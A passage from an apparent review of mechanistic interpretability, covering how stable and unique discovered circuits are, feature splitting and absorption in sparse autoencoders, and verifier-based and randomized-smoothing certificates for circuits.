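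The main result held on a second task, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are". Transfer between bands was 94 to 99 per cent, but circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger.

All of this evidence comes from one family of models, two simple tasks and one kind of variation in the input. Most of it also comes from one search method, ACDC. EAP-IG selected substantially different edges, but its circuits also showed no consistent advantage on the data they were found on. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so if the model used the same edges at different positions for rare and common words, the circuits would have looked interchangeable. The study also could not detect differences between learned features inside a component.

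### Variation with the data and the settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and argue that it should be reported with a measure of its uncertainty. They first computed the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, and for EAP's estimates of these effects it often exceeded the mean. A circuit search averages these unstable scores and then applies a cut-off, so a small change in an average can add or remove an edge.

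They repeated EAP-IG searches on three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives averages. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

| What changed | Mean overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the same dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

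Surprisingly, new data changed the circuits less than resampling the old data did. Resampling with replacement repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37 per cent of them, and this reduced variety may explain part of the difference. The rows are also not fully comparable, because one of the three tasks had no paraphrases.

The settings could matter even more. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven combinations of settings with their median circuit. On the task with the dates of a war, changing how EAP-IG averages scores and which replacement values it uses reduced the overlap to 0.086. On IOI, a related method that uses gradients at only two points had an overlap of 0.071.

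The low overlap is partly due to the circuits' sizes. The first comparison is between circuits of 10 and 28 edges, which share three edges, giving an overlap of 0.086. Even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one, the overlap would be only 0.36. These two circuits had almost the same error, 0.20 and 0.19, so they are competing explanations of the same behaviour. The IOI circuits are less informative. A circuit of nine edges shared one edge with a median circuit of six, but every IOI circuit in the comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so they do not reproduce the behaviour and are not competing explanations of it.

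Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets. Some methods already exceed 0.8 between random seeds. *Certified Circuits* (2026), for instance, reports an overlap of 0.97 for a procedure that leaves out borderline components.

### Prompt templates and a better score

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replied that some of this variation comes from the scoring method and some from the model. Their objection to EAP-IG is that it multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, even if the activation changes mostly where the gradient is small. Their own method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change that occurs at that step:

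score = g₀(z₁ − z₀) + g₁(z₂ − z₁) + … + g_{K−1}(z_K − z_{K−1})

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and from 1 to 10 in the second. The output rises by the same amount until the activation reaches 1, then stays constant, so the gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient, 0.5, by the total change, 10, and gets 5. CEAP multiplies the gradient in each half by the change in that half and gets 1 × 1 + 0 × 9 = 1, the true effect. If another edge has a true effect of 3 and both methods score it correctly, EAP-IG ranks the two edges in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues prove that when a function is a sum of separate branches, CEAP's scores always rank the branches by their true effects, but EAP-IG's may not.

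They then drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in four models. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were similarly faithful. But they analysed each prompt template separately, so the results do not show how much of the instability in the earlier experiments CEAP would remove.

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups that followed the prompts' templates, with high overlap within each group and almost none between them. A search that averages over templates may therefore mix several circuits, and its result will depend on the proportions of the templates. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. Training models to have few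 non-zero weights did not clearly help, because it raised the overlap between different tasks about as much as the overlap between templates.

They consider extreme scores on single prompts mostly harmless. In one case, adding edges raised the error from 0.27 to about 80. The likely cause is a divisor close to zero, as with the extreme scores that Miller and colleagues found.

### How many explanations fit a small network

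A better scoring method and more prompts can reduce noise, but they cannot distinguish between explanations that fit all the evidence equally well. This is an identifiability problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

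They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. More than one interpretation is possible because XOR can be computed by different steps, such as "p or q, but not both" and "p without q, or q without p". They also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, with perfect mappings for both.

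The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, and no network had only one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because it left less spare capacity.

These counts include many near-duplicates, because two circuits that differ by one dispensable edge count as two explanations. But the two algorithms for XOR do conflict, and preferring the smallest circuit does not resolve this. Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra node should rule out an entirely different explanation. They also accept that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), for example, two searches in Gemma-2-2B gave circuits with an overlap of 0.58 to 0.77, but the directions derived from them to change the model's behaviour were almost the same.

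Some evidence suggests the problem extends to language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that several faithful circuits with little overlap exist for the same task. A large model has so many possible sets of edges that some different sets produce nearly the same output. If the model's answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, the small remaining difference does not change the prediction. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

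### Noise, equivalent circuits and different mechanisms

Two circuits for the same behaviour can differ for at least three reasons. The search may be noisy, the model may allow several equivalent descriptions, or the model may use different mechanisms on different inputs. Repeated searches and transfer tests can distinguish these cases, but overlap alone cannot.

| Diagnosis | Repeated searches on the same kind of prompt | Each circuit run on the other's prompts |
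|---|---|---|
| Noise | Differ, but agree more as prompts are added | Works in both directions |
| Equivalent circuits | May keep differing, however many prompts there are | Works in both directions |
| Different mechanisms | Agree more than searches on different kinds | Fails in both directions |

The transfer test distinguishes the last diagnosis from the other two. It has to use faithful circuits, the same ablation method for both circuits, and edge-level scores. Source-level scores are unsuitable because they can make almost any circuit appear to transfer. If transfer fails in only one direction, the result is ambiguous. In the copying task, the 1.4B model's circuits for rare words were 92 per cent accurate on common words, but its circuits for common words were only 72 per cent accurate on rare words. The circuits for rare words were larger, which may fully explain the difference.

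By this test, some tasks do involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants and found that circuits transferred in both directions in only 43. For some pairs, including IOI variants in all three models, circuits transferred in neither direction. This supports Wu and colleagues' claim that templates activate different circuits. Their own evidence is mainly low overlap between the circuits.

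*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives evidence that circuits from different searches are not equivalent. Mahale searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of published settings, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median overlap between circuits was 4 per cent. About 48 per cent of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44 per cent mainly in late ones. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracy.

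Many of these circuits were simply poor. A third of them had only 10 edges, and circuits of that size were right about half the time. But even the large circuits, with accuracies of up to 95 per cent, agreed barely more than chance. The same calculation weakens one of the results of Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts. Two circuits that are each right 88 per cent of the time, as in the 1.4B model, would agree on

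0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 79%

of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. For the 410M model, with an accuracy of 96 per cent, the figure is 92 per cent. The circuits may be interchangeable on average and still fail on different inputs, which would violate the bounded-error requirement.

Successful transfer also does not show whether the search found two descriptions of one route or the model contains two routes. In the modified toy model, the circuits with a₁ and a₂ transfer perfectly although they use different detectors, and they would still transfer if a₂ detected "New York" by some other method. To find such redundancy, a researcher has to remove a₁ alone, then a₂ alone, and then both. Removing a whole circuit would not reveal it, because both circuits contain b, and the output falls to 0 without b. Shared components like b may also explain why removing any one of the 75 copying circuits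 reduced accuracy to almost zero. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that only targeted ablation of several circuits could show whether the models contain redundant routes, and they have not yet run that test.

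## Learned features at different dictionary sizes

A circuit can also have learned features as its parts, and then its resolution depends on the dictionary size. A sparse autoencoder learns its features by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_F(x))

averaged over many activations x. Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, each f(x) is the activation of one feature, and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Every feature's direction has length 1. Otherwise, longer directions with smaller activations would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a limit on how many features may be active.

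When the dictionary size F is small, features have to cover broad, common patterns, while a larger dictionary also has room for narrow ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. As dictionary size increased, the average error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, but the number of features active on a token stayed between 35 and 44.

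### Splitting and absorption

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, an effect called feature splitting. One was for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for encoded text.

A small example shows why the penalty rewards it. Suppose a network represents base64 text by a direction b plus one of three other directions for the kind of content, all of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for letters is then b + l. If the three kinds are equally common, the best reconstructions give these results:

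| Dictionary | Squared error | Sum of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| One feature for all base64 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Three features, one for each kind | 0 | 1.41 |
| Four features, for base64 and each kind | 0 | 2 |

The last dictionary matches how the network stores the information, but it uses two active features for every input. The three-feature dictionary merges b into each of the other directions. Its direction for letters is (b + l)/√2, and a single activation of √2 (about 1.41) reconstructs the input exactly. The loss is therefore lower without a general base64 feature, even if the dictionary has room for one.

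In feature absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". If their directions are s and t, "short" has the activation s + t and other S words have just s. With one feature for each direction, "short" activates both, and the activations add up to 2. But if the "short" feature has the direction (s + t)/√2, the "starts with S" feature doesn't need to activate on "short". The reconstruction is still perfect, and the sum falls to 1.41. Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss keeps falling as the specific feature absorbs more of the general one. Their proof doesn't fix the lengths of the directions, which makes the reduction in the sum larger (1 instead of 0.59), but the conclusion is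 the same with fixed lengths.

Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B. One feature appeared to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

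Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Absorption makes a feature's label unreliable, so someone monitoring a model with a deception feature could miss the cases that have a more specific feature of their own.

### Whether any dictionary is canonical

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would have these properties.

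Leask and colleagues tested completeness by stitching, which means moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. If adding a feature lowers the error, it carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it novel. If adding it raises the error, the smaller dictionary already contained most of this information, and the reconstruction includes it twice. They call such a feature a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead of being added alongside them.

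To sort the features quickly, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In GPT-2, a feature counted as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. They linked all pairs above this threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole. This way, they moved step by step from 768 features to 12,288. Adding novel features and swapping groups both reduced the error on average.

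Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest features in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, error was 0.589 higher than usual for the smallest dictionary and 0.293 higher for the second-smallest. The smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete as well as coarse. The experiment could not test whether the largest dictionary is also incomplete, because there was no larger one to take features from, but the error was still falling at that size.

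Stitching also gave a first sign that features are not atomic, because some reconstruction latents resembled several features in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with two features. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one. The larger dictionary has more features, but a feature for "blue square" is less basic than one for "blue" or "square".

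To look for such combinations, they built a meta-autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the feature directions of another dictionary. It had 2,304 meta-features and used about four of them to represent each of 49,152 GPT-2 features. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for science, famous people, Germany, and words starting with E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a feature's meta-features, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

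This is good evidence that many features in the large dictionary are not atomic, but weaker evidence about what the atoms are. The meta-features explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the model does not necessarily compute a direction as a sum just because it can be written as one.

### Agreement between seeds

Neither experiment rules out that each dictionary size has its own unique set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. An algorithm paired the features of the two dictionaries one to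 one to maximize their average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this standard the dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their features. When nine dictionaries were trained with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one still appeared in none of the other eight. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30 per cent. The unshared features were less interpretable on average, but many had clear meanings, so a single run probably misses features that a researcher would want to know about.

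Agreement fell as dictionaries grew, but rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders with the penalty described above than for those with a fixed number of active features. Earlier studies had reported over 90 per cent agreement in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and the older penalty.

A dictionary can reconstruct well without learning reproducible features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. They also prove that the features converge as data accumulate, but only if training finds the best dictionary and no other is equally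 good.

One-to-one matching is a strict test, close to the same-answer requirement. If one run has a general base64 feature and another has three specific ones, the general feature can match at most one of them, and the other two count as missing. Ghosh and colleagues cite two studies that suggest more agreement at a coarser level. In one, the spaces that the features span were similar even across different language models. In the other, features that varied with the seed carried little information and fell into small groups. Each group spanned about the same space in every run, although its individual directions differed.

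### Dictionaries trained to be coarse and fine at once

Because the penalty causes splitting and absorption, several researchers have changed the training objective. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. Training minimises the sum of five errors, one each for reconstructing the activation with only the first 2,048 features, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536.

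In the example of the word "short", suppose the inner dictionary contains only the "starts with S" feature. Its error is 1 if that feature is active on "short", and 2 if the feature is inactive, because the inner dictionary then reconstructs nothing. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error. With a single penalty on the full dictionary, absorption reduces the penalty by only 0.59λ, so it no longer lowers the total loss unless λ is large.

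On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 features active per token, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard dictionary. The nested dictionary needed one feature for each first letter, compared with the standard dictionary's three. But it explained slightly less of the variance (70 per cent instead of 72) and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

Nesting also provides a rule for translating between dictionaries, since dropping the later features turns the fine dictionary into the coarse one. The analyst still chooses the sizes, though, and using three levels instead of five improved reconstruction but made absorption worse. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting does not guarantee the same features across training runs with different seeds or across levels of sparsity.

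Minor changes to the dataset can considerably change the dictionary that an ordinary autoencoder learns. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) addresses this instability in models that process images. It restricts each feature's direction, which could otherwise point anywhere, to a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are nonnegative and sum to 1. This keeps the features close to the data, and it made the dictionaries more stable.

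A third approach trains the autoencoder to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* by inserting the reconstruction into GPT-2 small. For similar performance, their autoencoder needed about 28 active features per token, compared with 69 for one trained to reconstruct the activation. The feature directions within a dictionary were also less alike, which suggests less splitting.

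However, these features differed greatly between seeds, and the model's later activations no longer resembled the normal ones. Evidently, many sets of features can produce the same output through different intermediate activations. Braun and colleagues then added a penalty for changing the activations in later layers. The dictionary now needed about 37 active features, but its features were similar across seeds. In this case, requiring faithfulness to the model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs also removed much of the ambiguity.

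### Two theories from 2026

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under the original penalty. For a "dog" feature and a "labrador" feature whose directions are at an angle θ, let g be the activation of the "labrador" feature minus its average, rescaled so that its lowest value is −1. Then −cos θ must lie within the range of values that g takes while "dog" is inactive.

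If the two features were independent, this range would usually be wide enough to allow any angle. But every labrador is a dog, so "labrador" is always inactive when "dog" is inactive. The range shrinks to the single value −1, so cos θ = 1 and the two directions must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain separate features for a category and one of its members. Splitting and absorption both avoid this problem by making the features mutually exclusive. After absorption, the "dog" feature in effect means "a dog of some other breed".

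Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of features in an autoencoder for GPT-2 small and found no violations on the kind of text used in training, but did find some on German and French Wikipedia and on computer code. For instance, a feature that responds to French loanwords in English was active throughout French text, including whenever a certain grammatical feature was. Whether two features form a hierarchy thus depends on the data as well as the model.

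This penalty does not limit splitting. If an input activates two features, a new feature that points straight at the input can reconstruct it with a smaller total activation, just as 1.41 replaced 2 above. With enough features, one optimal dictionary has a feature for every data point. Because the penalty would produce splitting whether or not networks have hierarchies, splitting is not evidence that they lack them. Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they do not cover the particular encoders that different autoencoders use.

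Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the opposite end. They assume that atoms exist, meaning that the model builds every activation from at most K of M fixed directions, and ask what autoencoders should then find. They prove that, if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller dictionary that is still exact must use at least 2K features on some inputs. They also prove that undersized dictionaries recover the most common atoms first. If p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … are the frequencies of the atoms, a dictionary of size m recovers atom i when

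pᵢ ≥ C · (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + …)

for some constant C, provided that the dictionary may use K features at a time.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into lists of numbers. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

- **Features of small dictionaries should persist in all larger ones.** About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in each of the five larger sizes.
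- **Dictionaries trained on different data should share features.** Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions.
- **General features that split should return in larger dictionaries.** In one of the models, a feature for words starting with "a" did so.

The table shows how often that feature was active on words with four different beginnings.

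| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The loss at intermediate sizes disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features per text as the largest. Peng and colleagues suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features.

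The 70 per cent figure and the 30 to 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found come from different tests, so they may not conflict. Peng and colleagues asked whether the features of a small dictionary recur in larger ones, which offer more possible matches, and compared only decoder directions. Small dictionaries also contain mostly common features, which tend to be the most stable.

The two theories also conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different objectives. Dorrell's penalty always favours a smaller total activation, so a "blue square" feature is useful even if "blue" and "square" features already exist. Under a limit of K active features, using fewer than K brings no benefit. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 separate features can represent the same combinations as 100 combined ones and leave 80 dictionary entries free for other concepts. Whether a dictionary contains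 separate or combined features may thus depend on how its designer enforces sparsity.

The results do not prove that atoms exist. Features could also persist because all the dictionaries share a training method. Agreement between the two embedding models is better evidence, but their largest dictionaries had only about 11,000 closely matching features out of 131,072. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the internal activations of language models, where most of the evidence for splitting comes from.

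### Translating between dictionaries

Splitting is a legitimate refinement if the specific features together still convey what the general one did. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a feature for the letter L that splits into one for capitals and one for lower case. We can recover the general feature by checking whether either is active, and the same rule works for the three base64 features.

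Absorption breaks this rule, because the features that activate in place of "starts with S" have labels such as "short" that do not mention the letter. In the small example, the information can still be recovered by multiplying each feature's activation by the component of its direction along s and adding the results. The "starts with S" feature contributes 1 for most S words, and the absorbing feature contributes √2 × 1/√2 = 1 for "short". This calculation requires knowing s. Chanin and colleagues obtained such a direction from outside the dictionary, by training a classifier on words with known first letters.

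A rule that translates activations correctly between dictionaries can still fail for interventions. Suppose a coarse dictionary has a base64 feature with direction b, and base64 letters produce the activation b + l. Ablating the feature subtracts b and leaves l. In the split dictionary, the corresponding ablation removes the feature for base64 letters, which subtracts b + l and so also erases the information that the text consists of letters. To match the coarse ablation, a researcher has to subtract only the component that the three split features share.

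Causal abstraction requires a valid translation to predict both activations and the effects of interventions. The translation rule should also be fixed before the test and simple enough that it could fail, since a flexible enough map can align almost anything. Stitching meets only part of this standard, because it shows that groups of features can replace each other without increasing the reconstruction error, but not that ablating either group has the same effect on the model's output.

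In 2025 a team at Anthropic published attribution graphs, which trace how a transcoder's features contribute to a particular output. The graphs contained so many features that the team grouped those with related meanings and similar roles by hand into supernodes. For example, when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, several features related to Texas formed one supernode. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

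This experiment is good evidence that the group as a whole represents the state. It is weaker evidence for the group's exact boundaries, because a group with one feature more or fewer might pass the same test. Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance suggests a further check. If "Texas" is the right unit for this answer, shifting activation between Texas features without changing their combined contribution should leave "Austin" as the answer. If the answer changes, the supernode has merged features that the model uses differently.

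## Proofs that an explanation holds across a range of changes

A researcher could shift activation between the Texas features a hundred times, see "Austin" every time, and still miss a shift that changes the answer. If those shifts were chosen at random, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 3 per cent of such shifts would change the answer. A certificate is a proof that the explanation holds for every change within a stated range, including those that nobody has tried.

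Such a proof may need very little arithmetic, even to cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose each of the toy model's three inputs can take any value from 0.9 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1. Then a = n + y − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1, b lies between 0.9 and 1, and the output a + b − 1 lies between 0.7 and 1.

Programs called verifiers do this for real networks. In principle they can give exact answers for any ReLU network, but the problem is NP-hard, and every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size. Verifiers therefore often compute bounds that are guaranteed to contain the true output but may be too wide to answer the question.

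### Circuits checked by a verifier

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to find circuits in image models. They choose a few images and a region around them, which contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of a chosen image by at most a small radius. A circuit C is input-robust if its output stays close to that of the model M throughout the region:

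|C(z) − M(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region

Here δ is the tolerance, and the parts outside the circuit stay fixed at constants such as zero. This is the bounded-error requirement applied to a circuit.

Since faithfulness scores depend on what replaces the removed parts, a second definition lets these parts take any values h that they have on some image in the region. A circuit is patching-robust if

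|C(x, h) − M(x)| ≤ δ for every such h and every chosen image x

Verifiers normally check properties of a single network, such as whether any input in a region can push the output past a limit. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same image, and the verifier searches for one that makes their outputs differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the circuit receives the fixed image x while the model receives any image in the region, and extra wiring copies the model's activations into the removed parts of the circuit.

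Like ACDC, the search tries removing one part at a time, but it accepts a removal only if the verifier can prove that the circuit still meets the bound. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search with a simpler check, which measured the difference only on the three chosen images, and then used the verifier to count how many of the resulting circuits were input-robust. The datasets contain small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images for steering a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet).

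| Dataset | Parts in the model | Circuit size, three-image check | Share robust, three-image check | Circuit size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The certified circuits had only one to three more parts than those from the simpler search, but took minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second. On MNIST, they contained most of the neurons that the simpler search had found, plus about four others.

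The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of sampling, because the simpler search did not use any perturbed images. Testing a few hundred of them at each step might have helped considerably. A circuit also fails if it exceeds the tolerance on a single image in the region, even if the predicted class stays the same. When Hadad and colleagues instead required circuits to preserve half of the winning class's lead over the runner-up, 73 per cent of the MNIST circuits from the simpler search passed, up from 19 per cent.

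The radius matters just as much. For the MNIST results in the table, each pixel could change by up to 0.01. At a radius of 0.05, none of the circuits from the simpler search was robust, and the certified circuits contained an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so they were hardly smaller than the network.

A small radius can allow patching-robust circuits to be smaller, because the removed parts keep nearly their normal values. On MNIST, the circuits that the simpler search found had about 20 neurons with zero ablation and about 19 with mean ablation, and fewer than 60 per cent of them were patching-robust. The certified circuits were all patching-robust, with only 17 neurons. In the toy model, suppose a circuit consists of a alone, and b can take only the values it has when the inputs are between 0.9 and 1. On "New York marathon", the output then stays between 0.9 and 1, so the circuit is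 patching-robust with a tolerance of 0.1, although the model needs b as much as a.

The MNIST results follow this pattern, with certified circuits growing from 11 neurons to 23 as the radius rose from 0.005 to 0.05. In a separate experiment that required both kinds of robustness, one search removed every part of the network and the empty circuit still passed. An empty circuit takes all its activations from a neighbouring image, so it passes whenever the model's own output varies by less than the tolerance across the region. Hadad and colleagues left this case out of their results, but it shows that a valid proof can certify an explanation with no content.

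### Four kinds of minimality

Researchers prefer small circuits, but a circuit can be minimal in several senses. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four with a network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0
- v₆ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the output always equals x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it also outputs x₂ for every input when the removed parts are set to 0.

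| Kind of minimality | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some part breaks it | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

(Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. But removing any one of those five changes the output, so that circuit is locally minimal as well. The full network is a better example because v₆ does nothing.)

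A search that removes one part at a time can get stuck at the circuit made of v₁, v₂ and v₃, because reaching v₁ alone requires removing two parts at once. The search can get stuck because adding a part can make a faithful circuit unfaithful, as happens when v₂ is added to v₁. If adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful (a property called monotonicity), a single pass of removals always ends at a subset-minimal circuit.

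Hadad and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, monotonicity holds when a circuit must be input-robust and patching-robust at the same time. The region that supplies the replacement values must include the region of inputs, and any mixture of activations from different images in the replacement region must also occur on some single image. A part outside the circuit can then take any value from the replacement region. Adding that part to the circuit restricts it to its value on the current input, which was already one of the possibilities, so the worst case cannot get worse. The second condition is demanding because a mixture can give two copies of the same detector different activations, which no single image can do.

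To find the smallest possible circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are sets of parts whose removal breaks the full model. Under monotonicity, a faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. In the toy model with two "New York" detectors, b alone is a blocking set, and a₁ and a₂ together form another. The smallest circuit therefore contains b and either a₁ or a₂. On MNIST, they searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which took thousands of verifier calls per image and gave a lower limit on circuit size. Some of the circuits from the one-at-a-time search met this limit, so they were provably as small as possible.

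Several explanations can each be provably minimal. The XOR network has five subset-minimal circuits: v₁ alone, and four that pair one of v₂ and v₃ with one of v₄ and v₅. The first copies x₂, and the others reconstruct it from x₁ and a comparison of the two inputs.

### Votes over random subsets of the data

A verifier can certify a given circuit, but the search might have returned a different circuit from slightly different examples, as repeated searches often do. *Certified Circuits*, by Anani and colleagues, addresses this problem. The method works with any search algorithm:

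1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p.
2. Run the search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this many times, and count how often each part of the network ends up in the circuit.
4. Include a part if its share of the votes exceeds a threshold τ, and exclude it if the share of votes against it exceeds τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the part out of the circuit.

The idea of certifying each part of an output separately comes from *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), where one unstable pixel could otherwise prevent certification of the whole image. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies attribution maps in the same way.

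The certificate covers every dataset that differs from the original by at most r edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one example. The formula is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. It comes from *RS-Del* (2023), which developed the method for detecting malicious software. The reasoning is simplest for replacements. Suppose someone replaces r examples. With probability pʳ, a run deletes all of them, and the search then works with the same data as it could have had before. If a part had a share μ of the votes on the original dataset, at most 1 − pʳ of this share came from runs that kept at least one of the r examples. The new share is therefore at least

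μ − (1 − pʳ) = μ − 1 + pʳ

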